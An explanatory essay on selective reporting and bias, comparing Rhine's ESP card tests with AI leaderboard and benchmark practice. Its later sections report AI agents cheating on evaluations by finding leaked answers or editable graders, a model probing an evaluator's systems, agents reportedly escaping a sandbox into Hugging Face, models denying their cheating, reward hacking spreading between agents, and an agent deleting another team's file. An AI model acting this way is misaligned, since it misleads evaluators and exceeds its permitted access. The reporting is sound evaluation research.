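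As the literature grows, the gap widens between Rosenthal's and Scargle's estimates of how many unreported studies would be needed to explain the published results, because Rosenthal's estimate depends on the square of the summed z-scores. Under Scargle's kind of selection, the number needed grows only in proportion to the number of published studies.

| Published studies, averaging z = 1.5 | Rosenthal's fail-safe number | Hidden studies if only the best sixth appear |
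|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 | 50 |
| 100 | 8,200 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 830,000 | 5,000 |

A large fail-safe number can therefore give false reassurance. But strict selection leaves traces that readers can look for. In this example, no published study would have a z-score below 0.97, and most would lie just above it.

### A file drawer for Rhine's total

Rhine reported a surplus of 7,219 hits in 85,724 trials. The standard deviation would have to be at least 4,388 hits for that surplus to fall below 1.645 standard deviations. That would take 4,388² ÷ 0.16, or about 120 million trials, nearly all of them unreported. At two minutes a run, they would take one experimenter about 80 years of full-time work. Rosenthal's method therefore implies that unreported results can't explain the total.

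Far fewer unreported runs are needed if the experimenters kept only the runs with 6 hits or more. A guesser scores that well by chance in 38% of runs, and those runs average 7.05 hits. Rhine reported an average of 7.1, or 7.0 after the correction for deliberate misses. To produce the results in his book this way, his group would have had to hide only about 5,500 runs (138,000 trials), with an average of 3.7 hits per run.

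| What the experimenters would have hidden | Hidden trials needed |
|---|---|
| Trials averaging exactly 20% hits | 120 million |
| Every series of 100 trials with fewer than 27 hits | 1.5 million |
| Every run with fewer than 6 hits | 138,000 |

The first row shows how many unreported trials would make the total nonsignificant, and the other two show how many would produce the reported average from guessing alone. Discarding single runs requires the fewest unreported trials because scores based on fewer trials vary more, leaving more extreme scores to select. A group that did about 86,000 reported trials in three years could conceivably have done another 138,000.

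But this explanation conflicts with the scores in the book. If Rhine had dropped every run below 6, no group of runs could average less than 6. The miscellaneous subjects averaged 5.8 over 18,100 trials, and Linzmayer averaged 4.6 over the 900 trials he did while tired. Rhine also printed individual low scores by his best subjects, including two runs of 4 by Cooper and the run of 2 that ended Turner's distance series.

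The high scores don't fit selective reporting of guesses either. The best of roughly 9,000 guessed runs would usually be 13 or 14, but Turner scored 19, 16 and 16 in a row. The five other main subjects averaged 8.4 hits per run over 26,950 trials. To get that average from guessing, the experimenters would have had to discard nearly every run below 8 and hide about 180,000 trials that those five people alone had done in less than a year.

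A smaller number of unreported trials could still account for the weaker results. Pratt's 15 students scored 144 hits more than expected in 10,035 trials. Guessing would have produced the same surplus if someone had left out about 2,800 further trials, made up of a little over a third of the runs with 5 hits or fewer. Nothing indicates that Pratt did this, but it would have required leaving out far fewer trials than it would take to explain the scores of Pearce or Turner.

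### What the Duke group included and what its journal rejected

Prince wrote that Rhine could have left out the unwitnessed series but included them because he "wished to tell the whole story." Most of the omissions Rhine described were from particular averages, such as his estimate of the normal level of ESP, and he kept those trials in the totals. This openness makes large-scale selection less likely, but it can't rule out missing series, because the only list of the group's series is the one Rhine published.

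In 1940 Rhine, Pratt and three colleagues answered their critics in the book *Extra-Sensory Perception After Sixty Years*. Etzel Cardeña, editor of the *Journal of Parapsychology*, which Rhine helped found, credits the book with the first systematic use of meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from many studies. Pooling the published research is a good answer to anyone who thinks the case rests on a few lucky experiments, but a weaker one to Feller, because the pool contains only what researchers chose to report. The chance-level series with 43 psychology students, which Rhine and his colleagues described in 1940, shows that they were willing to print some failures.

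The journal's later policy made the problem worse. *80 Years of the Journal of Parapsychology* (Palmer, 2018) describes a 1950 editorial in which Rhine defended rejecting most studies with chance results. He made an exception for studies with a new method or a useful lesson, and insisted that authors report all the results of each published study. He called it a "wrong impression" that leaving out a fruitless study could undermine conclusions from significant ones.

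Rhine defended the policy again in 1975, arguing that a nonsignificant study has no bearing on an independent significant one. The following year John Beloff, Richard Broughton and Brian Millar replied in a letter that a significant result may be due to luck, and that researchers find this out when attempts to repeat it fail. Dick Bierman made a similar argument in a separate letter.

Suppose 100 laboratories each test people who are only guessing, and a journal prints only the results that are significant at the 5% level. It will print about five. The experiments are independent, so the other 95 results don't change the odds in any of these five. But readers need to know about those 95 to see that luck alone would produce about five successes.

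Rhine replied that the journal would print abstracts of nonsignificant studies and send full copies to readers on request. This would solve much of the problem, as long as authors still submitted such studies. The Parapsychological Association, the field's professional society, denounced the suppression of chance results, though Palmer notes that its statement didn't name the journal. The 1934 totals predate the journal, so its policy couldn't have affected them, but the policy does make a surplus pooled from studies the journal later published harder to trust.

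### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of unreported results in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by votes. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 10 points should win about 51% of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

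Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the operators gave the developer the score privately and then removed the model. The public saw scores only for models that the developer later released.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count the models being tested this way. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 contests in which they asked the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. They traced 64 private models to ten organizations. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Several members of the team disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a competing developer.

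Meta tested 27 variants, but that count doesn't show how it chose among them. Its leaderboard entry for Llama 4 Maverick also differed from the model it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized for human preference. Arena then added the public version to the leaderboard. Users of the public model therefore had reason to doubt the original score, even if luck played no part in it.

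### How much private testing can add

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives conflicting figures for the simulated gain from private testing. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points from ten variants, while its main text and appendix give about 50 points from 20. Both can't be right under the same assumptions, since testing 20 variants should produce a larger gain than testing ten. By the formula for the best of several scores, the first figure requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only about 27.

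In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of this spread. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena added that the simulation had mixed real differences between variants with luck in the voting. It argued that the purpose of a benchmark is to choose variants that really are better.

The effect of luck in the voting is easier to estimate. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues estimate that picking the highest score from 50 identical variants would add 17.7 points, but their approximation runs high, and the exact expected gain is about 14. LMArena got about 11 from its own simulation. The two sides' estimates of luck are therefore much closer than their headline figures.

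The table below shows both kinds of gain for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, assuming that the variants' true scores follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Top score's lead over the average variant | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical variants) | 13 points | 0 | 13 |
| 10 points | 24 points | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 42 points | 38 | 4 |

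The total gain rises as the variants differ more, but the part due to luck falls, because a truly better variant is more likely to come first. LMArena is therefore right that a large gain would mostly reflect a better model. But a developer with 27 tries still has an advantage over an equally capable rival with one. LMArena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as its system had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

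"Better" here also means better at winning votes on this leaderboard. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one base model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 arena questions, went from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the gain might not carry over to the leaderboard. The experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on one kind of test without improving in general.

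### Submitting the same model twice

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

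LMArena correctly answered that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. Each margin was about 21 points either way, so the gap had a standard deviation of about 15 points, and a gap of 17 by chance is unsurprising. But best-of-N selection uses such chance differences to raise the published score. A developer who could publish the higher of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average, and with this pair would have moved past four competitors without changing the model.

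The 38-point gap between the larger models is about 2.2 standard deviations, which suggests a real difference. But one pair of models is weak evidence of how much other developers' variants differ.

### What Arena changed

The inflation in a selected score shrinks as new votes arrive, because the selection affected only the old ones. If all votes count equally, a score selected on 3,000 votes keeps half its inflation after 3,000 more. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived after release.

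The policy that Arena (2026) updated on 30 April goes further by marking as preliminary the score of any model first tested anonymously, however many variants the developer tried. It is less specific about fresh votes, requiring only "enough" of them. Developers who list a model before its public release must confirm in writing that it's identical to the one they intend to release. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can halt it and Arena publishes the score, which prevents optional stopping.

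Developers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published and for a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. The 2026 policy requires neither, so readers still don't know how many variants a developer tested to get a leading score, although new votes remove the luck from that score over time.

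### The hidden-selection curve

Outsiders seldom know how many variants a developer tested privately, so Yang and Chen (2026) reversed the question, as Rosenthal had. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, they asked how many private variants a developer could have tested before its published lead over a rival stopped being convincing.

Their calculation also meets Scargle's objection, because it treats the published score as the highest of the set. They assume the case in which luck has the most room, where every variant is exactly as good as the rival. If a developer tests k variants, the probability that the best one leads by more than m is the average, over all values of G, of

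1 − Φ((m − G) ÷ √(1 − ρ))^k

Here m is the lead, measured in standard deviations of a single model's score, G is the luck that affects every variant's lead equally, such as a poor score by the rival, and ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores. The function Φ gives the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below a given level. For any given G, the variants' remaining luck is independent, so their probabilities multiply, which gives the power k, as in 1 − (1 − α)^k for independent tests.

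To draw the curve, an analyst picks a correlation and finds the largest k for which this probability is at most 5%, then repeats the calculation for other correlations. If the curve is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, the lead would remain significant with up to 17 hidden variants, provided every pair of them was correlated at 0.56 or more. It would not remain significant with 27. The curve doesn't estimate how many variants the developer tested.

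Variants of the same model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so choosing the best of them raises the score less than choosing the best of as many independent tries. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen examined, testing 27 variants raised the threshold for a significant lead by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent tries would. The lead would need a z-score of about 2.3 to 2.8, compared with 1.645 for one variant and 2.9 for 27 independent ones.

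The correlation between variants' scores is hard to estimate because it depends on how the scores are combined and resampled. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model and tested them on about 14,000 MMLU questions and 1,319 math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Across all the questions together, the typical correlation was about 0.9. But the leaderboard they were studying gives each benchmark equal weight, and scores on GSM8K are noisier because it has fewer questions. GSM8K supplied 91% of the variation in the combined score, and the correlation between the variants' combined scores was only 0.46. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of individual questions, it rose to 0.92. An analyst who used the wrong figure could badly misjudge how much hidden variants might inflate a lead.

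### An audit of 394 leads

Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. They had 395 models' answers to 28,659 questions from six benchmarks, which gave them 394 comparisons between closely ranked models from different developers.

In 391 of the 394, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant even before any correction for hidden variants. The median z-score was 0.17. The imaginary lead of 440 to 432 discussed earlier would not be significant either, with a z-score of about 1.2. The number of unreported results hardly matters for leads like these, because they would not be significant even if only one test had been run.

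The top model's lead had a z-score of 2.61. In the basic calculation, it would remain significant with 13 to 17 hidden variants at the lower correlations Yang and Chen considered, and with 27 if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69. When Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates, that minimum rose to 0.85. The second-ranked model's lead, with a z-score of 3.26, passed a Bonferroni correction for 27 tries, but the model was too similar to its rival for the curve to apply. On a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead with a z-score of 3.01 remained significant after every adjustment in the main analysis.

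These results don't show that the neighbors were equally good, or that any of the developers had hidden variants. The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on a different leaderboard. Neighbors in a crowded ranking are the hardest models to tell apart, but models many places apart can differ clearly. The method assumes that developers chose all their variants before seeing any benchmark results. If they used each score to design the next variant, the curve is not guaranteed to hold.

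### Choosing which benchmarks to publish

A developer can also create a file drawer with a single model by testing it on many benchmarks and publishing only some of the scores. Suppose a rival model is equally good, and the gap between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 2 points on each of 20 benchmarks. The developer's model will lead on about ten of them by luck. By withholding only the other ten or so results, the developer can publish a table in which its model wins on every benchmark, by an average of 1.6 points.

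Selective reporting is harder to see if different rows of a results table come from different variants of a model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Each score in such a table could be genuine even though no single model achieved them all.

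*GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication as a common concern and notes that outside testers sometimes get lower scores than developers. In its example, Google reported 71.8% on MMLU for a Gemini model, while outside testers found 65.2%. The test has about 14,000 questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain a gap of 6.6 points, though differences in prompts, settings or model versions might. The example shows that developers' figures need checking, but it isn't direct evidence that they withheld bad results.

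Omissions are also hard to interpret. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores for MMLU or the math test MATH-500. Leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, so a new score would have added little information. But the paper notes that developers may also omit a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

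*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for selective reporting more directly. It estimated each model's general ability from nine benchmarks that it classed as targets of developers' optimization, and again from ten others. If developers had been tuning their models to the first group or reporting only their best results, their models should have looked stronger on that group. The difference between the two sets of estimates was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against a large, general bias, but with only 19 benchmarks the test could easily miss an advantage of a point or two.

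*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) used published results to study how design choices affect language models. In a related check, the paper adjusted for the tendency of noisy results to look large and attract attention, and its main conclusions did not change. It could not adjust for designs that developers never trained or never reported.

Readers can look for some omissions by comparing the benchmarks a developer reports for a new model with those it reported for the previous one. A missing benchmark is more suspicious if rivals still report it and score well below the maximum, because saturation then can't explain why the developer dropped it.

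## Checking for leaked answers, recording errors and cheating

The checks so far can rule out luck as the source of a score, but they can't identify the actual source. Diaconis thought this made many significance tests of psychic claims pointless. He argued that nobody should have taken simple chance models seriously in a complex, badly controlled experiment, so "rejection of such models is not of particular interest."

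### Why more trials make a bias look stronger

Luck averages out over a long series, but bias does not. If an occasional glimpse of a card raises a guesser's hit rate from 20% to 21%, the expected surplus in n trials is n ÷ 100 hits. The standard deviation is about 0.4 × √n, so the z-score averages √n ÷ 40.

| Trials | Extra hits from the bias | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.5 |
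| 85,724 (Rhine's total) | 857 | 7.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 25 |

If a tester answers doubts by running more trials under the same conditions, the result looks more convincing but is just as biased. Stuart's 7,500 trials averaged only 6.05 hits a run, yet his z-score was 9.1. At the same hit rate, 500 trials would have given a z-score of 2.3.

A few leaked cards per run could produce averages like Rhine's. A subject who knows k of the 25 cards in a run and guesses the rest averages k + (25 − k) ÷ 5 hits, or 5 + 0.8k. Knowing one card gives 5.8, the average of Rhine's miscellaneous subjects. Reaching his overall average of 7.0 would take knowing two or three cards per run, and reaching the 8.4 of the five other main subjects would take about four.

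### Cues from the cards

In the ordinary procedure, Pearce shuffled the pack himself because he felt that shuffling gave him more "contact." Rhine or Pratt cut the pack, and Pearce then picked it up and lifted off each card as he called it. Rhine also tested him under conditions meant to rule out sensory cues.

| Condition | Trials | Hits per 25 | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
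| Ordinary procedure | 5,000 | 9.2 | 29.5 |
| Looking away from the cards | 650 | 10.7 | 14.6 |
| Looking away, and calling before lifting | 475 | 12.4 | 16.2 |
| New cards, first three uses | 1,675 | 9.3 | 17.8 |
| Cards behind a screen | 300 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Calling down through an untouched pack | 1,625 | 7.4 | 9.7 |
| No contact with the cards | 275 | 6.7 | 2.9 |

Pearce's two lowest averages came when he couldn't handle the cards one by one, as you would expect if handling gave him clues. Rhine explained this by saying that almost any change of procedure upset Pearce at first. In the series without contact, the first four runs averaged 4.8 and the last four 8.5. The scores could have risen because Pearce got used to the procedure or because he found another cue.

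The cards sometimes gave clues. Rhine reported that Stuart once showed him a batch of cards in which those with rectangles were slightly broader. A subject who could feel the difference would get all five rectangles right. Guessing among the other four symbols on the remaining 20 cards would add five more hits on average, for a total of 10 a run, about Pearce's usual level. If Pearce had done this, his hits would have been concentrated on the rectangles, so one could test the idea by checking the original records. Rhine had later cards cut more evenly. The encyclopedia article *Extrasensory Perception (book)* quotes a critic who described other leaks, including symbols that showed faintly through cheaply printed backs and reflections in the tester's glasses.

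A glimpse of the bottom card could explain Pearce's unusual success with the last card of an untouched pack. But in the runs where Rhine counted hits by position, the last card accounts for only about 25 of Pearce's roughly 140 extra hits.

Diaconis's experience with the card performer B.D. suggests that sleight of hand can repeatedly deceive alert observers, though Rhine argued that this was impossible in a task as simple as card guessing. Diaconis saw B.D. glance at the bottom card while shuffling, then cut the deck so that a small step marked its place. The other observers, about ten psychology professors and five graduate students, could not correctly reconstruct what had happened. Diaconis calls this the "bundle of sticks" effect. A performer produces the same result by several methods, and observers rule out each one because they remember a performance in which it could not have worked.

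Rhine's reasoning is open to the same problem. He used new cards to rule out learned marks, a screen to rule out looking, and an electric fan to cover any whispering. He declined to consider combinations of these explanations because he thought he had eliminated each one completely. But a subject might read the card backs in one series and glimpse the bottom card in another. That would require several separate leaks, however, and the best argument for Rhine is that Pearce kept scoring above chance under so many conditions.

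Rhine also invited visitors to watch. Across eight sessions, Pearce made 578 hits in 1,800 trials with a visitor present. That is 8.0 per 25, or 12.8 standard deviations above chance. Rhine emphasized Pearce's average of 10.1 per 25 after adjusting to each visitor, but Rhine counted Pearce as adjusted from the point when his scores rose, which inflates that average.

One visitor, Wallace Lee, was a professional magician. In front of him, Pearce scored exactly at chance in his first 275 trials and made 92 hits in 400 overall, 1.5 standard deviations above chance. Lee said he was convinced. Rhine blamed the low scores on tonsillitis, and Pearce had already been scoring below his usual level before Lee arrived.

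### Mistakes in the records

Stuart did nearly all his guessing alone. He held the pack behind his back, recorded each call, and checked the cards after every five. He scored 315 hits above chance in the 7,500 trials, or 300 runs, so about one mistake in his favor per run would have produced the surplus. Rhine trusted him, and pointed out that the 140 trials he had witnessed averaged 6.15 hits per run, slightly better than the rest. But over so few trials, that average is only 1.4 standard deviations above chance, which is too weak to confirm the unwitnessed scores.

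Scoring errors can raise a total even if the checker is unbiased. By guessing alone, a run typically has 20 misses and 5 hits. If the checker marks 1% of each wrongly, then on average 0.2 misses per run become hits and only 0.05 hits become misses. Over Rhine's 3,429 runs, this would add about 514 hits, or 4.4 standard deviations, but that is only about 7% of his surplus. To explain all of it, the checkers would have had to count about one miss in ten as a hit and never a hit as a miss.

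The pure telepathy trials had a more serious weakness: to exclude clairvoyance, the agent wrote nothing down until after the subject's call. An agent who has just heard "star" may wrongly remember having pictured a star. Keeping the agent and subject out of earshot of each other avoids this problem, as long as the agent records each symbol before seeing the calls.

### The Pearce–Pratt series

Separating the subject from the cards should have removed most of these doubts. One series did this with Pearce, and Palmer (1978), in *Extrasensory Perception*, called it probably the most important of Rhine's early experiments. The series ran from August 1933 to March 1934 and had 37 sessions, usually of two runs each. It began with the runs at 100 yards that Rhine added to his book.

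In the Society for Psychical Research's account, Pearce and Pratt synchronized their watches in Pratt's room, and Pearce walked to a cubicle in the library. At the agreed time, Pratt took the top card of a shuffled pack and placed it face down on a book without looking at it. Each minute he replaced it with the next card, while Pearce wrote down his calls. After the last card, Pratt turned the cards over and recorded their order. Each man gave Rhine a sealed copy of his record, which made it hard to alter either record afterward without being caught.

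Pearce made 558 hits in 1,850 trials, or 7.5 hits a run. His total was 10.9 standard deviations above the 370 expected by chance. He could not have touched the cards or heard Pratt whisper, but nobody watched him in the library.

C. E. M. Hansel, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, thought Pearce could have walked back and watched Pratt record the cards. As Martin Gardner described the theory in The New York Review of Books in 1966, Pearce could have entered an empty room across the corridor from Pratt's, stood on a chair, and looked through the glass above the door. Hansel tried something similar at Duke. He left a researcher running through a pack, crept back along the hall, looked through a crack above the door, and got 22 of 25 cards right.

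Pearce would have needed to see only about 235 of the 1,850 cards, or three a run, to produce his surplus. Pratt could have prevented this by locking the door, covering the windows and shuffling the cards after recording them, or by having someone stay with Pearce.

Pratt's defenders replied with the building's original blueprints, which Hansel had been unable to get. Palmer wrote that the blueprints discredited the theory, and the parapsychologist Ian Stevenson argued in 1967 that Hansel's plan put the rooms in the wrong places. Hansel answered that his plan was not to scale and that Pearce could have watched from the corridor instead. Palmer also objected to Hansel's general practice of rejecting any experiment if someone can think of a way to fake it. A critic who follows that rule can reject almost any experiment, because he can always accuse the experimenters as a last resort.

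Palmer is right that a possible method of cheating is not evidence that Pearce cheated, and nobody has shown that he did. But the experimenters offered the series as evidence of clairvoyance, so they needed to exclude ordinary ways of learning the cards. The blueprints count against one proposed line of sight, but they don't show where Pearce was. Peeking and clairvoyance would both make 558 hits far more likely than guessing would, so the score favors either explanation over luck but does little to distinguish between them.

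### How investigators caught Soal

In Soal's tests of the early 1940s, Basil Shackleton seemed to name the card two places ahead. These tests were among the most tightly controlled in the field, and their z-scores were very high. The case against them came from a witness and from details in the records.

One of Soal's assistants reported seeing him alter figures in the lists of targets. The score sheets had a double line after every five spaces, and in 1960 Hansel reported that the hits clustered in the third and fourth spaces of each group. Gardner gives the odds against this as more than 100 to 1. If that figure applies only to this pair of spaces, the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because there are ten possible pairs and nobody had predicted which one would stand out.

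When Hansel asked for the original sheets, Soal said he had lost them on a train in 1946, although he had written in 1954 that anyone could recheck them. According to Palmer, another investigator later could not find the target sequences in the published sources Soal said he had used. In 1974, Christopher Scott and Philip Haskell reported patterns in the data that fitted the assistant's story.

Palmer still considered the case inconclusive in 1978, the year Betty Markwick published much stronger evidence. She found that Soal had reused stretches of earlier target lists and that extra digits interrupted some of the copies. Most of the extra digits were hits, and without them the scores fell to about chance.

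No significance test on Soal's totals could have revealed the fraud, because inserted hits count the same as real ones. Markwick needed the full lists of targets and calls to detect it. The fraud shows that a respected experimenter could cheat despite elaborate controls, but it doesn't show that Rhine or Pearce did.

### Leaked answers and faulty keys in AI tests

Contamination affects a benchmark score much as a glimpse of the cards affects a card-guessing score. If a model can solve 70% of the questions on its own and has also memorized the answers to a random tenth of them, it will score 73%. The extra 3 points are 1.5 standard deviations on a 500-question test and nearly 8 on a 14,000-question test, although the same share of answers leaked in both.

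An agent can also find the answers during the test. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (2026), several well-known benchmarks, including WebArena and Terminal-Bench, leave answers in files or on websites that the agent can reach. In others, the grader runs on the same system as the agent or relies on a file the agent can edit, so an agent could get a passing score without solving the task. Testers have to read the logs to learn whether an agent used any of these weaknesses.

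InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Errors in the answer key usually lower a strong model's score. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly will score 95%. A model that scores 99% must have matched some of the wrong answers, so it has either seen the key or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

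An impossible task can expose cheating in a similar way, because no honest agent can pass it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once set such a task by accident. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system, and set off a security alert.

### How often AI agents cheat

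*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges from the Cybench benchmark. Each challenge hides a "flag," a string of text that the agent must find by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. The agents could search the web, where solutions to many challenges were available. An AI judge, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer then checked the logs for agents that had looked up solutions or searched their own test environment for the flag.

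| Instruction to the agent | Tasks with attempted cheating | Tasks passed | Tasks passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about cheating | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Solve the challenge legitimately | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

With no instruction, 37% of the passes involved cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between the 41.5% pass rate and the 26.1% rate without those passes to cheating, but 26.1% is too low as an estimate of what the models could do. When told to work legitimately, the models passed 36.0% of the challenges without cheating, so they had evidently been looking up solutions to some challenges they could solve. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges with no instruction, only eight of them without cheating, and 20 with the ordinary instruction, all without cheating. The first prompt didn't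 forbid web searches, so some of the "cheating" broke no stated rule, but a pass that relied on a published solution still isn't evidence that the model could have found its own.

How evaluators treat cheating can change a result enormously. The independent evaluator METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so it was not a neutral compromise.

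Asking a model whether it cheated isn't enough to detect cheating. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least sometimes, and when asked afterward, the models called their behavior wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

Cheating can also spread when agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those who then saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Results from agents that share work are not independent, so a thousand of them provide less evidence than a thousand separate attempts would.

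The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

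Differences of a few percentage points are hard to interpret because there were only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Running the same scenarios more times wouldn't rule this out. A single scenario can't explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, because that model must have cheated in at least 16 of them.

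These rates can't be subtracted from a model's score on another benchmark. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary they shouldn't. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using, which wouldn't necessarily raise a test score. And a model that rarely cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios might cheat more often where the answers are easier to reach.

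## Repeating the test on new material

The luck in a selected score doesn't carry over to new cards or questions. If a tester fixes the subject, the procedure and the measure before a new test begins, earlier selection can't inflate the new score, however many candidates the tester tried the first time.

A statistical correction depends on knowing how many attempts were made, and even the right correction is accurate only on average. A model whose true accuracy is 75% will average 75% on sets of 500 new questions without any correction, though a single retest could easily come out at 73% or 77% by luck.

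In a comment printed with Utts's paper, the statisticians M. J. Bayarri and James Berger distinguish repeating a test to reduce random error from repeating it to detect a bias. More runs under the same conditions reduce only random error, since any leak would still be there. Selection can also bias the retests if people publish only the successful ones or choose the measure after seeing the new data.

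A single failed retest can mislead too. Suppose an unbiased first experiment, not selected from a larger set, gave a z-score of 2.46. Bayarri and Berger calculate a 72% chance that a second experiment of the same size will be significant at the one-sided 5% level. Any second z-score above 1.02 would strengthen the combined evidence, though most people would call 1.1 a failure. But if the 2.46 was the best of many tests of pure guessing, the chance of a significant repeat is only 5%.

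### Coover's 10,000 guesses

John Edgar Coover, a psychologist at Stanford University, published a large card-guessing experiment in 1917, ten years before Rhine came to Duke. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Coover Telepathy Experiments* describes the design. An agent drew one of 40 playing cards, and a die roll determined whether the agent looked at it. A student in another room then tried to name the card.

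About 100 students made 10,000 guesses. Each guess had a 1 in 40 chance of being right, so the expected number of hits was 250, with a standard deviation of 15.6. Coover found no significant difference between trials in which the agent looked at the card and trials in which the agent didn't, and concluded that there was no telepathy. In the 1930s the British psychologist Robert Thouless pooled both kinds of trial and found 44 more hits than expected, which is 2.8 standard deviations, or odds of about 200 to 1.

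Part of the dispute was about the threshold. Utts reports that Coover got a p-value of 0.0062 in one analysis but required 0.0000221 before he would accept a cause other than chance. That threshold is about 4.2 standard deviations, or 316 hits. Thouless called it absurdly high. Coover died while writing a reply, and his successor John Kennedy finished it, arguing that something as improbable as telepathy needed stronger evidence.

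The two sides were also testing different hypotheses. The philosopher F. C. S. Schiller pointed out that the trials in which the agent didn't look were a test of clairvoyance. If clairvoyance exists, both kinds of trial could succeed equally, and comparing them would show no difference. But recording errors would also raise both scores equally, and the design relied on the comparison to cancel them out. Coover blamed such errors for the surplus of hits, which could be explained by about one miss in 220 being recorded as a hit. The psychical researcher Whately Carington searched the records for signs of error, leaks or cheating and thought all three unlikely.

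Rhine noticed that most of the successes came from only eight students, five of whom did equally well in both conditions. Luck alone would produce some of this concentration. If each of 100 guessers made 100 guesses, the luckiest eight would average about 5.7 hits instead of the expected 2.5, or about 26 extra hits in total. Schiller had calculated odds of more than 50,000 to 1 from the 14 highest scorers. Coover replied that he too could find such results if he chose his data selectively.

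Retesting those eight students with new cards could have settled the argument. If they really averaged 5.7%, another 1,000 guesses would have given about 57 hits, against 25 expected by chance, a difference of 6.5 standard deviations. Rhine regretted that Coover had not concentrated on his high scorers.

### Other departments try the cards

W. S. Cox of Princeton tested 132 people with playing cards in 1936 and found no evidence of ESP in 25,064 trials. In 1938 the psychologist Joseph Jastrow, a critic of Rhine, listed further failures at Colgate, Chicago, Southern Methodist, Glasgow and London. He wrote that none of them had found anyone who could score above chance in rigidly conducted experiments.

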